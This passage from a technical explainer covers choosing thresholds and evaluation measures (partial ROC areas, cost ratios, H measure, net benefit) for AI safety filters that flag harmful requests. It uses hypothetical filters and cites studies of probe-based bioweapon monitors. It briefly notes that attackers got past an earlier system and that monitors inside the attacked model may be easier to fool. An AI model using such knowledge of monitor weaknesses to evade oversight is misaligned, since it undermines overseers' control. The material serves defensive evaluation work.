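Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, use the same range and spell out that they scale the result to run from 0 to 1. In symbols, for a range from $a$ to $b$,

$$\text{log-scaled area}=\frac{1}{\ln(b/a)}\int_a^b D(u)\,\frac{du}{u}$$

This is still an average detection rate, but the factor $1/u$ gives a thin strip at 0.1% a hundred times the weight of an equally thin strip at 10%. The range can't start at zero, because zero is infinitely many tenfold steps below any other rate. Random guessing scores about 0.02 over the range from 0.1% to 10%, so these values aren't comparable with McClish's, where guessing scores 0.5.

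By this measure A gets 0.652 and B gets 0.509.

| Range of false-alarm rates | Weighting | Average detection rate of A | Average detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | ordinary | 58.2% | 36.0% |
| 0% to 5% | ordinary | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| 0% to 10% | ordinary | 71.8% | 72.5% |
| 0.1% to 10% | ordinary | 72.3% | 73.1% |
| 0.1% to 10% | logarithmic | 65.2% | 50.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | logarithmic | 59.5% | 32.8% |

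The fourth and fifth rows cover the same part of the same two curves and differ only in weighting. B is better at rates above 3.8%, where the curves cross. Within the range covered by the two rows, those higher rates get about 63% of the weight on the ordinary scale and 21% on the logarithmic scale.

Logarithmic weighting makes sense for someone who doesn't yet know whether the ceiling will be closer to 0.1% or 10%. A research team whose filter might end up in several products is often in this position, since the published figures for Gmail and Fable 5 suggest that tolerances differ widely between products. For an operator with a firm 1% ceiling, logarithmic weighting from 0.1% to 10% would put half the weight on rates the operator has already ruled out. The sensible range for that operator ends at 1%, and A wins over that range under either weighting.

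### What the log-scaled area showed about cheap filters

Cunningham and colleagues used the log-scaled area to measure how much detection a filter loses when it reuses computation the guarded model already does. Each filter read a prompt and judged whether it sought help with biological weapons. The team trained the filters on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set had around 4,000 harmful prompts made by disguising dangerous biology questions, some with disguises that weren't in the training data. Another 2,500 came from people who had attacked an earlier system and got a harmful reply.

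Three of the filters were linear probes that handled a prompt's tokens differently. The first averaged the activations over the whole prompt. The second was trained the same way but scored each token, kept a running average of the scores, and used the highest value that average reached. The third added a question to the end of the prompt asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, then read the activations at the last token. A fourth filter was a copy of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained. The team compared these four with separate classifiers of several sizes.

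| Filter | Approximate extra computing, as a share of the guarded model's | Result by log-scaled area |
|---|---|---|
| Separate full-size classifier | 100% | best |
| Last layer retrained | 4% | level with the 25% classifier, or slightly better |
| Separate large classifier | 25% | close to the full-size one |
| Separate medium classifier | 9% | above both better probes |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
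| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Separate small classifier | 2% | below both better probes |
| Separate smallest classifier | 0.6% | above the whole-prompt probe |
| Probe averaged over the whole prompt | 0.1% | worst |

The costs of the retrained layer and of the two cheapest probes are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

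The two 0.1% probes had the same training, but one did worse than the smallest classifier and the other beat a classifier that used about twenty times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the dangerous part of a long prompt may be only a few words, and averaging over the whole prompt dilutes their effect. They also tried retraining the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, but any gain from retraining more layers was within the variation between training runs.

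The usual training statistic, validation loss, would have been a poor basis for choosing a filter. The partly retrained models had a much higher validation loss (the average error on examples like the training data) than separate classifiers that did equally well by the log-scaled area. The team's explanation is that a filter built on a larger model performs better on unfamiliar prompts, and the validation data contained few such prompts.

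The ranking comes with two caveats. Nobody had attacked these particular filters. The human attackers had been working against different models, without knowing of the probes, and a probe might turn out easier to fool than a separate classifier because it sits inside the model under attack. The harmless test prompts also included many that merely sounded dangerous, so a 1% false-alarm rate on this test would probably be well below 1% on live traffic. That makes an upper limit of 10% less lax than it looks, but it also means that nobody can read a production threshold off these curves. (The team went on to pair the cheap filters with an expensive one, which cut the cost by more than ten times.)

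Martin and Roger use the full area by default and switch to the log-scaled area only when a classifier is very strong. The full areas of very strong classifiers are all close to 1, which makes the classifiers hard to tell apart. This choice is reasonable for a study that tests whether training on one kind of harm carries over to another and doesn't need to set a threshold.

### An area or a single point

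For the operator of A and B, the simplest comparison is still the most useful. At the 1% ceiling, one filter catches 66 harmful requests a day and the other catches 52. A partial area weights results at 0.2% as heavily as results at 1%, but an operator who can accept 1% has no reason to run the filter at 0.2%.

The partial area can even be larger for the worse filter. Suppose the ceiling on false alarms were 5%. A's average detection rate up to that point is 67.6% and B's is 60.0%, so the partial area is larger for A. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, B catches 80 harmful requests a day and A catches 74. The curves cross at 3.8%, yet the ordinary partial area remains larger for A until the ceiling reaches about 9.4%. This is because the average includes A's big lead at very low false-alarm rates, even when the operator would never use those rates.

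The case for using a partial area is stronger when the operator can't say exactly where the filter will run. This is more common than it may seem, because a cautious method of setting thresholds can land well below the ceiling, as it did for the high-stakes monitors that Gao tested. Their detection rate at the 5% ceiling would have overstated how much they caught in use, and a partial area covering the lower rates would have been a fairer guide.

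An area also helps a team compare dozens of versions of a filter during development. The detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate depends on a single threshold, and one or two odd harmless examples can shift it. The Anthropic team averaged over a range to reduce this noise, though averaging doesn't remove all of it. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas may lack statistical power and can depend strongly on the chosen range.

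Robin and colleagues point out that testing two curves at one false-alarm rate is equivalent to comparing their partial areas over a very narrow range. Widening the range reduces noise but includes results the operator may not care about. In McClish's head-scan example, as Carrington and colleagues report it, the two curves differed significantly at a 10% false-alarm rate but not over the range from zero to 10%. Both results can hold because a gap at the edge of a range can shrink when it is averaged with the rest.

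In the data on brain bleeding, the comparison between two tests depends heavily on the region chosen. For false-alarm rates up to 10%, the neurological scale and a blood protein called S100β had almost the same raw area, 0.031 and 0.030 (p = 0.8). For detection rates above 90%, the scale's area was much larger, 0.043 against 0.014 (p = 0.005). Robin and colleagues disregarded the second result because they needed a test with few false alarms. This was honest because the medical purpose, picking out patients for special care, determined the region. Hand's concern about people who choose their own false-alarm rate would apply to a team that tried several regions and reported the most flattering one.

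Reporting more than one measure makes this harder. Zhang and colleagues report the full area, the rescaled partial area up to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. In one test, which used the same plain prompt format throughout, a rival method had a larger full area than theirs, 0.988 to 0.965. But their method had a larger partial area than the strongest competitor, 0.952 to 0.938, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it found 90% of related models, compared with 82% for the strongest competitor. Someone who publicly accuses others of copying would want the method that makes fewer false accusations, but would have chosen the other one if they had looked only at the full area.

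### Training a filter for the usable range

If the partial area is the right measure, it makes sense to train the filter to maximise it. Ordinary training lowers the average error over all examples. A filter can reduce that average by giving even lower scores to harmless requests that it already scores low, without improving detection below the ceiling.

Training for the partial area uses only pairs made up of a harmful example and one of the highest-scoring harmless examples. The aim is to put the harmful one on top. A plain count of correctly ordered pairs won't do as a training target, because it stays flat while scores change slightly and then jumps when two of them swap places. That gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Kumagai and colleagues, like others before them, replace the count with a smooth curve. With labelled data and a range that starts at zero, the quantity to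 minimise is

$$L=1-\frac{1}{N^+K}\sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\left(s_i^+-s_{(k)}^-\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

There are $N^+$ harmful examples with scores $s_i^+$, and $s_{(k)}^-$ is the $k$-th highest score among the harmless examples. $K$ is the number of harmless examples inside the range, so with a 1% ceiling and 10,000 harmless examples, $K$ is 100. A harmful example that scores 2 higher than a harmless one adds 0.88 to the sum, and one that scores 2 lower adds 0.12. Each training step changes the scores, so the algorithm has to find the highest-scoring harmless examples again.

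Kumagai and colleagues add a way to do this without any examples labelled harmless. Security teams often have lists of known attacks and a great deal of unsorted traffic, and sorting the traffic takes experts and raises privacy problems. The trick is to treat the traffic as a mixture. If $\pi$ is the base rate and $t$ the threshold, then

$$\text{false-alarm rate}(t)=\frac{\text{flag rate}(t)-\pi\times\text{detection rate}(t)}{1-\pi}$$

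At its 1% ceiling, filter A flags 9,999 harmless and 66 harmful requests out of a million, a flag rate of 1.0065%. Subtracting 0.01% × 66% and dividing by 0.9999 recovers the 1% rate for harmless requests. The correction is tiny here because harmful requests are rare, but it would be large if they made up a fifth of the traffic. The same subtraction, applied to pairs of examples, gives the partial area. The method needs a known or estimated base rate, and an error in that rate carries through to the thresholds. Kumagai and colleagues got good results with the method on ten datasets of images and tabular records, but none of the datasets contained chatbot conversations.

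Training a filter on only the usable part of the curve is harder when that part is narrow, because few harmless examples count. One such algorithm selects the highest-scoring harmless examples in each small batch of data. With a 1% ceiling on false alarms and 100 harmless examples in a batch, only one would count. Developers can use bigger batches or a wider range. *A boosting method for maximizing the partial area under the ROC curve*, which combines many weak predictors of disease into a strong one, used false-alarm rates from zero to 10%. It also suggests that using a narrow band away from zero would come close to maximising detection at one fixed false-alarm rate.

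Gao's exploratory retraining of the refusal monitor is the closest thing to a test on a safety monitor. When Gao retrained the monitor for false-alarm rates up to 10%, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, even though the area under the full curve fell. When Gao retrained it for rates up to 5%, detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao doesn't explain the drop, but halving the range also halves the number of harmless examples that count in training, which may be part of the reason.

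A developer who wants to train this way should also keep the ordinary version of the filter and compare the two at the intended threshold on data not used to build either.

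## Weighing missed harm against false alarms

Filter A beats filter B under the 1% ceiling, where A catches 66 harmful requests a day. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, B would catch 90, but it would also stop 90,000 more harmless requests a day than A does at the ceiling. The ceiling excludes this option whether or not the 24 extra catches are worth the extra false alarms. To decide whether they are, an operator has to say how bad each kind of error is, usually by stating a cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed harmful request.

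### The cost of each threshold

The expected cost of running a filter at a given threshold is the cost of its misses plus the cost of its false alarms:

$$\text{cost per request}=\pi\,(1-D)\,C_{\text{miss}}+(1-\pi)\,F\,C_{\text{alarm}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the base rate, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. The cost ratio $R$ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

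At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a cost ratio of 1,000, A's misses cost 0.0001 × 0.38 × 1,000, or 0.038 units per request, and its false alarms cost 0.9999 × 0.005, or 0.005 units. The total is 0.043 units per request, or 43,000 a day. With no filter, the 100 harmful requests each day would cost 100,000 units.

| False-alarm rate | A, ratio 1,000 | B, ratio 1,000 | A, ratio 10,000 | B, ratio 10,000 |
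|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no filter) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 46,000 | 81,000 | 451,000 | 801,000 |
| 0.5% | **43,000** | 65,000 | 385,000 | 605,000 |
| 1% | 44,000 | **58,000** | 350,000 | 490,000 |
| 5% | 76,000 | 70,000 | **310,000** | 250,000 |
| 10% | 122,000 | 110,000 | 320,000 | **200,000** |
| 30% | 312,000 | 302,000 | 420,000 | 320,000 |

(Daily cost in false-alarm units, rounded. Bold marks the cheapest setting in each column.)

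At a ratio of 1,000, A is the better filter, and its best threshold is stricter than the ceiling requires. At 10,000, B has a much lower total if the operator can go to 10%. If the 1% ceiling holds, A has the lower total, 350,000 compared with 490,000 for B. The choice of filter therefore depends on the ratio and on whether the ceiling is fixed.

If the operator counts a missed harmful request as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, it should switch both filters off. Missing all 100 harmful requests would mean a loss of 1,000 units, compared with 1,450 for filter A and 1,800 for filter B at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

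Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, implies a ratio of 1. On this traffic, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, which beats A and B at every threshold in the table. Accuracy is still widely used. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated a yes-or-no classifier used accuracy.

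### Where to stop on the curve

Lowering A's threshold in steps and checking the benefit of each step is a quicker way to find the best threshold than filling in a table.

- From 0% to 0.1%, A catches 55 harmful requests and stops 1,000 harmless ones, or about 18 for each catch.
- From 0.1% to 0.5%, it catches 7 more and stops 4,000 more, or about 571 for each.
- From 0.5% to 1%, it catches 4 more and stops 5,000 more, or 1,250 for each.
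- From 1% to 5%, it catches 8 more and stops 40,000 more, or 5,000 for each.

An operator who considers a missed harm 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should accept any threshold change that adds fewer than 1,000 false alarms per additional harm caught, which means stopping at 0.5%.

On the ROC chart, the steepness of the curve measures what a step buys. The best point is where the slope of the curve falls to

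$$\frac{dD}{dF}=\frac{(1-\pi)/\pi}{R}$$

The numerator is the odds that a random request is harmless, here 9,999 to 1. With a ratio of 1,000, the target slope is about 10. The slope of A's curve drops from 17.5 to 8 at 0.5%, passing the target at that corner. Provost and Fawcett picture this with parallel lines that have the target slope. All points on one line have the same expected loss, and lines nearer the top left of the chart have lower loss. The best threshold is where the line with the lowest loss touches the curve.

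The same arithmetic gives the range of cost ratios for which each threshold is best.

| False-alarm rate | Best for A at ratios of | Best for B at ratios of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (flag nothing) | under 18 | under 50 |
| 0.1% | 18 to 571 | 50 to 200 |
| 0.5% | 571 to 1,250 | 200 to 417 |
| 1% | 1,250 to 5,000 | 417 to 1,428 |
| 5% | 5,000 to 12,500 | 1,428 to 5,000 |
| 10% | 12,500 to 20,000 | 5,000 to 25,000 |
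| 30% | 20,000 to 58,300 | 25,000 to 350,000 |
| 100% (flag everything) | over 58,300 | over 350,000 |

The table implies that an operator who runs A at exactly the 1% ceiling, and considers that the best trade-off, is treating one missed harmful request as equivalent to between 1,250 and 5,000 false alarms. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 20,000 false alarms should go well past 1%, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 300 should stay below it.

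The implied weight on a miss depends on the filter as well as on the operator's values. The same 1% ceiling on B's curve implies a ratio between 417 and 1,428. If the operator replaced B with A and kept the ceiling, the implied weight would go up even though nobody's view of the harm had changed. This suggests that most ceilings are probably set by what users and reviewers will tolerate rather than by a judgement about how bad the harm is.

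### The same rule as a cut-off on probabilities

If a filter's score is a well-calibrated probability, so that 20% of the requests scored 0.2 really are harmful, the operator can skip the ROC curve. Letting a request through costs $pR$ on average, where $p$ is its probability of being harmful, and flagging it costs $1-p$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+R}$$

If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 0.1%, so the filter should flag even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan's central point in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is that when one kind of error is much worse than the other, it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Anthropic's "safety margin" for Fable 5 follows the same logic.

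The cut-off works only if the probabilities suit live traffic, and developers usually train filters on data with far more harm in it. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds. If the share of harmful examples was $\pi_0$ in training and is $\pi_1$ in use, then

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Suppose a filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a request a 90% probability of harm. The odds of harm are 9 to 1 in training, but only 9 to 9,999 on the service that A and B guard. That is a probability of 0.09%, just below the 0.1% cut-off. The equivalent cut-off on the training scale is 91%, so a threshold that looks high can reflect a very cautious policy. The correction assumes that only the base rate differs between training and the service. That assumption fails if the training set is full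 of unusually hard attacks, or of harmless requests chosen because they look alarming.

Elkan also points out that the costs can differ between items. In his credit-card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. By the same reasoning, a service whose filter covers both spam and nerve agents should have a separate cut-off for each, because a single one would be too strict for spam or too loose for nerve agents.

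### When the operator knows only a range of costs

Many operators could say that a missed harm is between 500 and 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, though few could defend an exact figure of 1,000. Several methods use a range like that.

The ROC convex hull is the boundary formed by stretching a string over the top of the ROC curves of all the available filters. Provost and Fawcett prove that, for any costs and base rate, some point on the hull has the lowest expected cost. Any filter or threshold below the hull can therefore be discarded before anyone discusses costs. For A and B, the corners of the hull are the two ends, A at 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, and B at 5%, 10% and 30%. B at 1% and A at 5% are never the best choice if both filters are available.

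A range of cost ratios corresponds to a range of slopes, and so to a stretch of the hull. For ratios between 600 and 2,500, that stretch contains only A at 0.5% and A at 1%, so the operator can choose A now and decide between the two settings later. For ratios between 1,250 and 5,000, the candidates are A at 1%, which is better below about 2,857, and B at 5%, which is better above it. Here the uncertainty affects which filter to buy, so it is worth narrowing the range.

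Provost and Fawcett also mix thresholds from different filters, tossing a weighted coin for each request to decide which filter and threshold to use. Sending 30% of requests to A at its 1% threshold and 70% to B at its 5% threshold raises detection from 71.6% to 75.8% at a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, where the two filters' curves cross. However, an attacker who can resubmit a blocked request gets another toss. Tossing once per user would prevent that, but a fixed share of users would then permanently face the weaker setting.

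#### Cost curves

Slopes are hard to judge by eye. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, therefore redraw the chart so that cost itself is the vertical axis. The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the cost ratio:

$$x=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)},\qquad y=x\,(1-D)+(1-x)\,F$$

The value of $y$ is the expected cost as a share of the worst possible cost, which is the cost of getting every request wrong. On the service with A and B, a cost ratio of 10 corresponds to $x$ = 0.001, a ratio of 1,000 to 0.09, and a ratio of 10,000 to 0.50.

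Each threshold becomes a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left edge to its miss rate on the right. The line for A at 1% rises from 0.01 to 0.34, and the line for B at 5% rises from 0.05 to 0.20. They cross at $x$ = 0.22, which corresponds to the same ratio of 2,857 as before. A filter's cost curve is the lowest of its lines at each $x$, and the vertical gap between two filters' curves shows how much the better one lowers the cost. Equal heights at different values of $x$ don't mean equal costs, because the worst possible cost changes with $x$.

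The chart also shows when a filter is worse than having none. Flagging nothing gives the diagonal rising from the bottom left, flagging everything gives the falling diagonal, and a filter is worth running only where its curve is below both. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published experiment that had tested decision trees on sonar echoes at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. With one way of rebalancing the training data, the trees beat both diagonals only for $x$ between 0.28 and 0.75. The ratios of 5 and 10 lay outside that range, so always giving the same answer would have done better there than using the trees, which is easy to miss in a table of costs.

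#### Net benefit

Medical researchers mostly use a different version of the same idea. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because that probability reveals how the patient weighs an unnecessary treatment against a missed illness. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, write the resulting measure as

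$$\text{net benefit}=\pi D-\frac{t}{1-t}\,(1-\pi)\,F$$

where $t$ is the threshold probability. The factor $t/(1-t)$ is one divided by the cost ratio. Net benefit is thus the number of harmful items caught, minus the false alarms converted into harmful items, per item screened.

At a cost ratio of 1,000, A at 0.5% catches 62 harmful requests a day and stops 5,000 harmless ones, which count as 5. Its net benefit is therefore 57 a day, equivalent to catching 57 harmful requests with no false alarms. B's highest net benefit is 42 a day. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one.

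Clinicians usually compare the score directly with $t$, so a badly calibrated model loses net benefit even if it ranks patients well. Millard and colleagues suggest drawing a second curve that shows the best the model could do after recalibration. In their simulated example, where 20% of cases were positive, recalibration alone would have improved utility substantially for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6. An operator who sees a similar gap may need to rescale the scores rather than replace the filter.

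#### Averaging over the range

If one filter has the lower loss across the whole plausible range of cost ratios, the choice is easy. If not, someone has to average over the range, and Millard and colleagues warn that the better filter can then depend on the unit used to measure losses. To illustrate this with filters A and B, suppose the cost ratio is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000, and the operator has no ceiling and can set the threshold after learning the ratio.

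| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at 1,000, in false alarms | 43,000 | 58,000 |
| Cost at 10,000, in false alarms | 310,000 | 200,000 |
| Average cost | 176,500 | **129,000** |
| Net benefit at 1,000, in harmful requests | 57 | 42 |
| Net benefit at 10,000, in harmful requests | 69 | 80 |
| Average net benefit | **63** | 61 |

B has the lower average loss but A has the higher average net benefit, even though both averages use the same curves and the same beliefs. Measuring loss in units of false alarms treats the harm of a false alarm as fixed and the harm of a miss as uncertain. Averaging net benefit assumes the reverse. For a safety filter, the severity of a miss is usually the bigger unknown, which favours measuring in false alarms, and hence B. But an operator who knows how severe a miss would be and is unsure how much users mind being blocked should lean towards A.

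Flores and colleagues offer a third convention, which holds the sum of the two costs constant. Their method averages the cost over only a chosen range of threshold probabilities. It replaces any score outside the range with the nearest endpoint, calculates the mean squared error, and subtracts the error the true labels would have after the same replacement. The result is proportional to the average cost across the range.

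One test of this method used breast-cancer risk, where doctors disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 3% or somewhere in between. Those thresholds treat a missed case as about 59 and 32 times as bad as a false alarm. Of the four models tested, one trained with a 2% threshold in mind was the best within the disputed range, although it was the worst by the usual error measures over all thresholds. The area under the full curve wouldn't have picked it either, since it scored 0.591 and the leader scored 0.606.

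The method needs scores that are probabilities, which is harder to achieve for rare harms than for cancer. Ratios from 1,250 to 5,000 correspond to probabilities from 0.08% to 0.02%. Among 10,000 requests correctly scored at 0.05%, only about five would be harmful, so it would be hard to check whether the scores were right, even with a large test.

### What the full area assumes about costs

Hand's 2009 paper argues that the full area under the ROC curve has cost ratios built in, even though nobody has to supply one to calculate it. It also argues that these ratios differ between classifiers.

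The argument begins with an operator who always picks the cheapest threshold for whatever costs apply. Every cost ratio then has a best threshold, and every threshold on an outward-bulging curve is best for some cost ratio. To average the lowest achievable cost over many situations, the operator must decide how much weight each ratio gets. Hand shows that if the weights follow the filter's own distribution of scores, the average comes out as

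$$\text{average lowest cost}=2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$$

with the two error costs scaled to add up to 1. So ranking filters by the full area is the same as ranking them by average cost, with weights that each filter's scores have supplied. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and then announcing that the one with the larger number is taller.

The effect is large for A and B. All points on a straight stretch of the curve are equally good at one particular ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm, so that ratio gets the weight of the whole stretch. For both filters, false-alarm rates from 30% to 100% account for about 70% of the weight. That weight goes to a ratio of 58,300 for A and 350,000 for B. The next 20% goes to a ratio of 20,000 for A and 25,000 for B. The largest share of the weight therefore treats a miss as six times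 as bad under B as under A, although the harm from a miss does not depend on which filter is used.

Hand's objection also applies to partial areas. Below the 1% ceiling, the implied ratios are 18, 571 and 1,250 for A but 50, 200 and 417 for B. Flores and colleagues make the general point that restricting the range does not remove the objection.

#### The H measure

Hand's remedy is to fix the weights in advance and use them for every classifier. Let $c$ be the share of the two error costs that belongs to a miss, so that $c=R/(1+R)$. The H measure is

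$$H=1-\frac{\int L(c)\,w(c)\,dc}{\int L_{\max}(c)\,w(c)\,dc}$$

where $L(c)$ is the filter's lowest achievable cost and $L_{\max}(c)$ is the cost of the better of the two trivial policies, flagging nothing or flagging everything. A useless filter scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Hand would prefer experts to choose the weights $w(c)$. For anyone who can't, he proposes a default proportional to $c(1-c)$, known as the Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks where the two errors are equally bad. He calls this default arbitrary but argues that a shared standard at least lets researchers compare results.

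It is a poor standard for rare harms, because over 99% of its weight falls on cost ratios below 18, where the right decision is to switch off both A and B. A scores about 0.003 and B about 0.0002. In 2014 Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos proposed a different default for heavily unbalanced data. Its peak is at the ratio of harmless to harmful items, which is 9,999 here, but the distribution is so broad that half its weight still falls on ratios below 2.4, and about 90% on ratios below 18. With this default, A scores 0.042 and B 0.008.

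A ranks higher under both versions, almost entirely because it is better at its strictest thresholds, which correspond to cost ratios that few operators of a safety filter would accept.

#### The reply

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, trace Hand's result to the assumption that people always choose the best threshold. They think that is too optimistic. Many users have never seen a ROC curve, and a threshold that was ideal on test data may not be ideal later. Their alternative draws an item at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. If all positions on the horizontal axis of a cost curve are equally likely, then

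$$\text{average cost}=\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2}+\frac{1}{4}$$

The cost weights are now the same for every classifier, so the incoherence objection fails. Flach and colleagues also note that the objection never applied to the full area under the curve when it is used to measure ranking.

The mathematics of their defence is sound, but no real operator sets thresholds this way. On the service with A and B, 99.99% of randomly drawn items are harmless, so this procedure would set the false-alarm rate above 1% about 99 times in 100. Hand's assumption that the operator always finds the ideal threshold is also unrealistic, but less so.

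Flach and colleagues' second argument is more damaging to the H measure. They show that H is the area under the cost curve with two changes. H averages over the cost ratio alone, whereas Drummond and Holte's horizontal axis also includes the base rate, and H uses Beta(2,2) weights instead of equal ones. Flach and colleagues see no strong reason for either change. The choice of axis matters a great deal when harms are rare. The plain area under the cost curve, where lower is better, is 0.114 for A and 0.077 for B, so it ranks B higher. H ranks A higher, even though both measures assume ideal thresholds and treat all classifiers alike.

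Suppose the operator has no ceiling and is confident that the cost ratio is between 500 and 2,500. A is better at every ratio in that range, so any weighting within it selects A. H gives the right answer and the full area gives the wrong one. If the range is 5,000 to 20,000, B is better throughout, so the full area is right and H is wrong. The operator can't tell from either measure which case applies. Adams and Hand made this point in 1999, in a passage that Drummond and Holte quote. They said that if the real cost ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing point, a summary over all possible ratios is worthless.

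The dispute is about what to do when nobody knows anything about how bad a missed harm is relative to a false alarm. An operator with even a rough range for that ratio is better off comparing the two filters' losses across the range, and choosing weights only if the filter with the lower loss changes within it.

### Harms that resist pricing

Hand describes relative costs as "extremely difficult to determine" even in banking, where losses are financial. The harms that worry AI developers most are even harder to estimate, because the expected harm from one missed request is the damage from a rare disaster multiplied by a tiny, unknown probability.

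Some invented figures show how much the best threshold can depend on a guess about the probability of disaster. Suppose a false alarm costs a user $1 worth of time, and the disaster would do $10 billion of damage. If one missed request in ten million led to the disaster, a miss would cost $1,000 on average, and the best false-alarm rate for A would be 0.5%. If one in 100,000 did, a miss would cost $100,000, and the cheapest policy with A would be to flag every request. The formula would return a precise threshold in both cases, but no data could show which probability is closer to the truth, since the disaster hasn't happened.

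The formula also assumes that total harm grows in proportion to the number of errors. But a service that blocks one request in ten is more than ten times as bad as one that blocks one in a hundred, because people stop using it. A single miss can also lead to many more, since an attacker who finds a phrasing that works can reuse it and pass it on. The 100 harmful requests may also differ in severity. If 99 are crude insults and one is a serious attempt to make a weapon, a filter that catches only the insults still has a detection rate of 99%.

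A hard ceiling on the false alarm rate avoids most of these difficulties. The operator chooses the setting that detects the most harm without exceeding the ceiling, a rule statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson criterion. Provost and Fawcett also describe a version for a team that can handle only a fixed number of cases a day. When harm is rare, the two rules are nearly the same, because almost all flagged cases are false alarms. Either way, the operator needs to know only how many false alarms users will tolerate or how many cases reviewers can handle, both of which a company can observe.

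The 1% ceiling also makes the decision much less sensitive to how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Under this ceiling, the choice is A at 1% whenever a miss is judged more than 1,250 times as bad. People who think a miss is as bad as 2,000 false alarms can therefore agree on the setting with people who think it is as bad as two million.

They would still disagree about whether 1% is the right limit, and they can check it by asking how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more harmful request. Moving from A at 1% to B at 5% would catch 14 more harmful requests a day and stop 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,857 for each extra catch. An operator who would gladly accept that trade has set the limit too low, unless users or reviewers can't tolerate more false alarms. If one missed harmful request counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, keeping to 1% is worse than running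 B at 10% by the equivalent of 150,000 false alarms a day. Keeping the service usable may justify that loss, but somebody should have to defend the choice.

If a missed request could do enough harm, an operator may set a minimum detection rate first and accept whatever false alarms follow. Catching 80% of harmful requests means a false-alarm rate of 14% with A and 5% with B, so an operator with that minimum would choose B. B would still miss 20 harmful requests a day, and any of them could cause a disaster. If the operator also keeps the 1% ceiling on false alarms, neither filter has an acceptable threshold. The operator then has to find a better filter, restrict who can use the service, or give up one of the two limits.

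## How the rarity of harm changes the comparison

At the 1% ceiling, filter A stops one harmless request in a hundred, yet more than 99% of the requests it stops are harmless. The false-alarm rate is the share of the day's 999,900 harmless requests that A stops, while precision is the share of the 10,065 stopped requests that are harmful. An operator who limits only the false-alarm rate can therefore end up with a filter that is wrong nearly every time it stops a request.

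### From the base rate to precision

With $\pi$ for the base rate, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, a filter correctly flags a share $\pi D$ of all traffic and wrongly flags a share $(1-\pi)F$. Precision is the correct share divided by the sum of the two:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives a form that is easier to use:

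$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{D}{F}$$

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a random request is harmful, multiplied by $D/F$. For A at the ceiling, $D/F$ is 66. On a balanced test, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 66 to 1, which is a precision of 98.5%. On the live service, they start at 1 to 9,999 and become 66 to 9,999, which is a precision of 0.66%.

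| Base rate | Precision of A at 1% false alarms | Precision of B at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 34.4% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.66% | 0.52% |

At the real base rate, A's precision is about 27% higher than B's, the same as the relative difference in their detection rates. On the balanced test, the two filters look interchangeable.

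Cutting false alarms raises precision much more than improving detection does. If A caught every harmful request at a 1% false-alarm rate, its precision would still be only 0.99%. Lowering A's false-alarm rate to 0.1% cuts its daily catches from 66 to 55 but raises its precision to 5.2%.

### The base-rate fallacy

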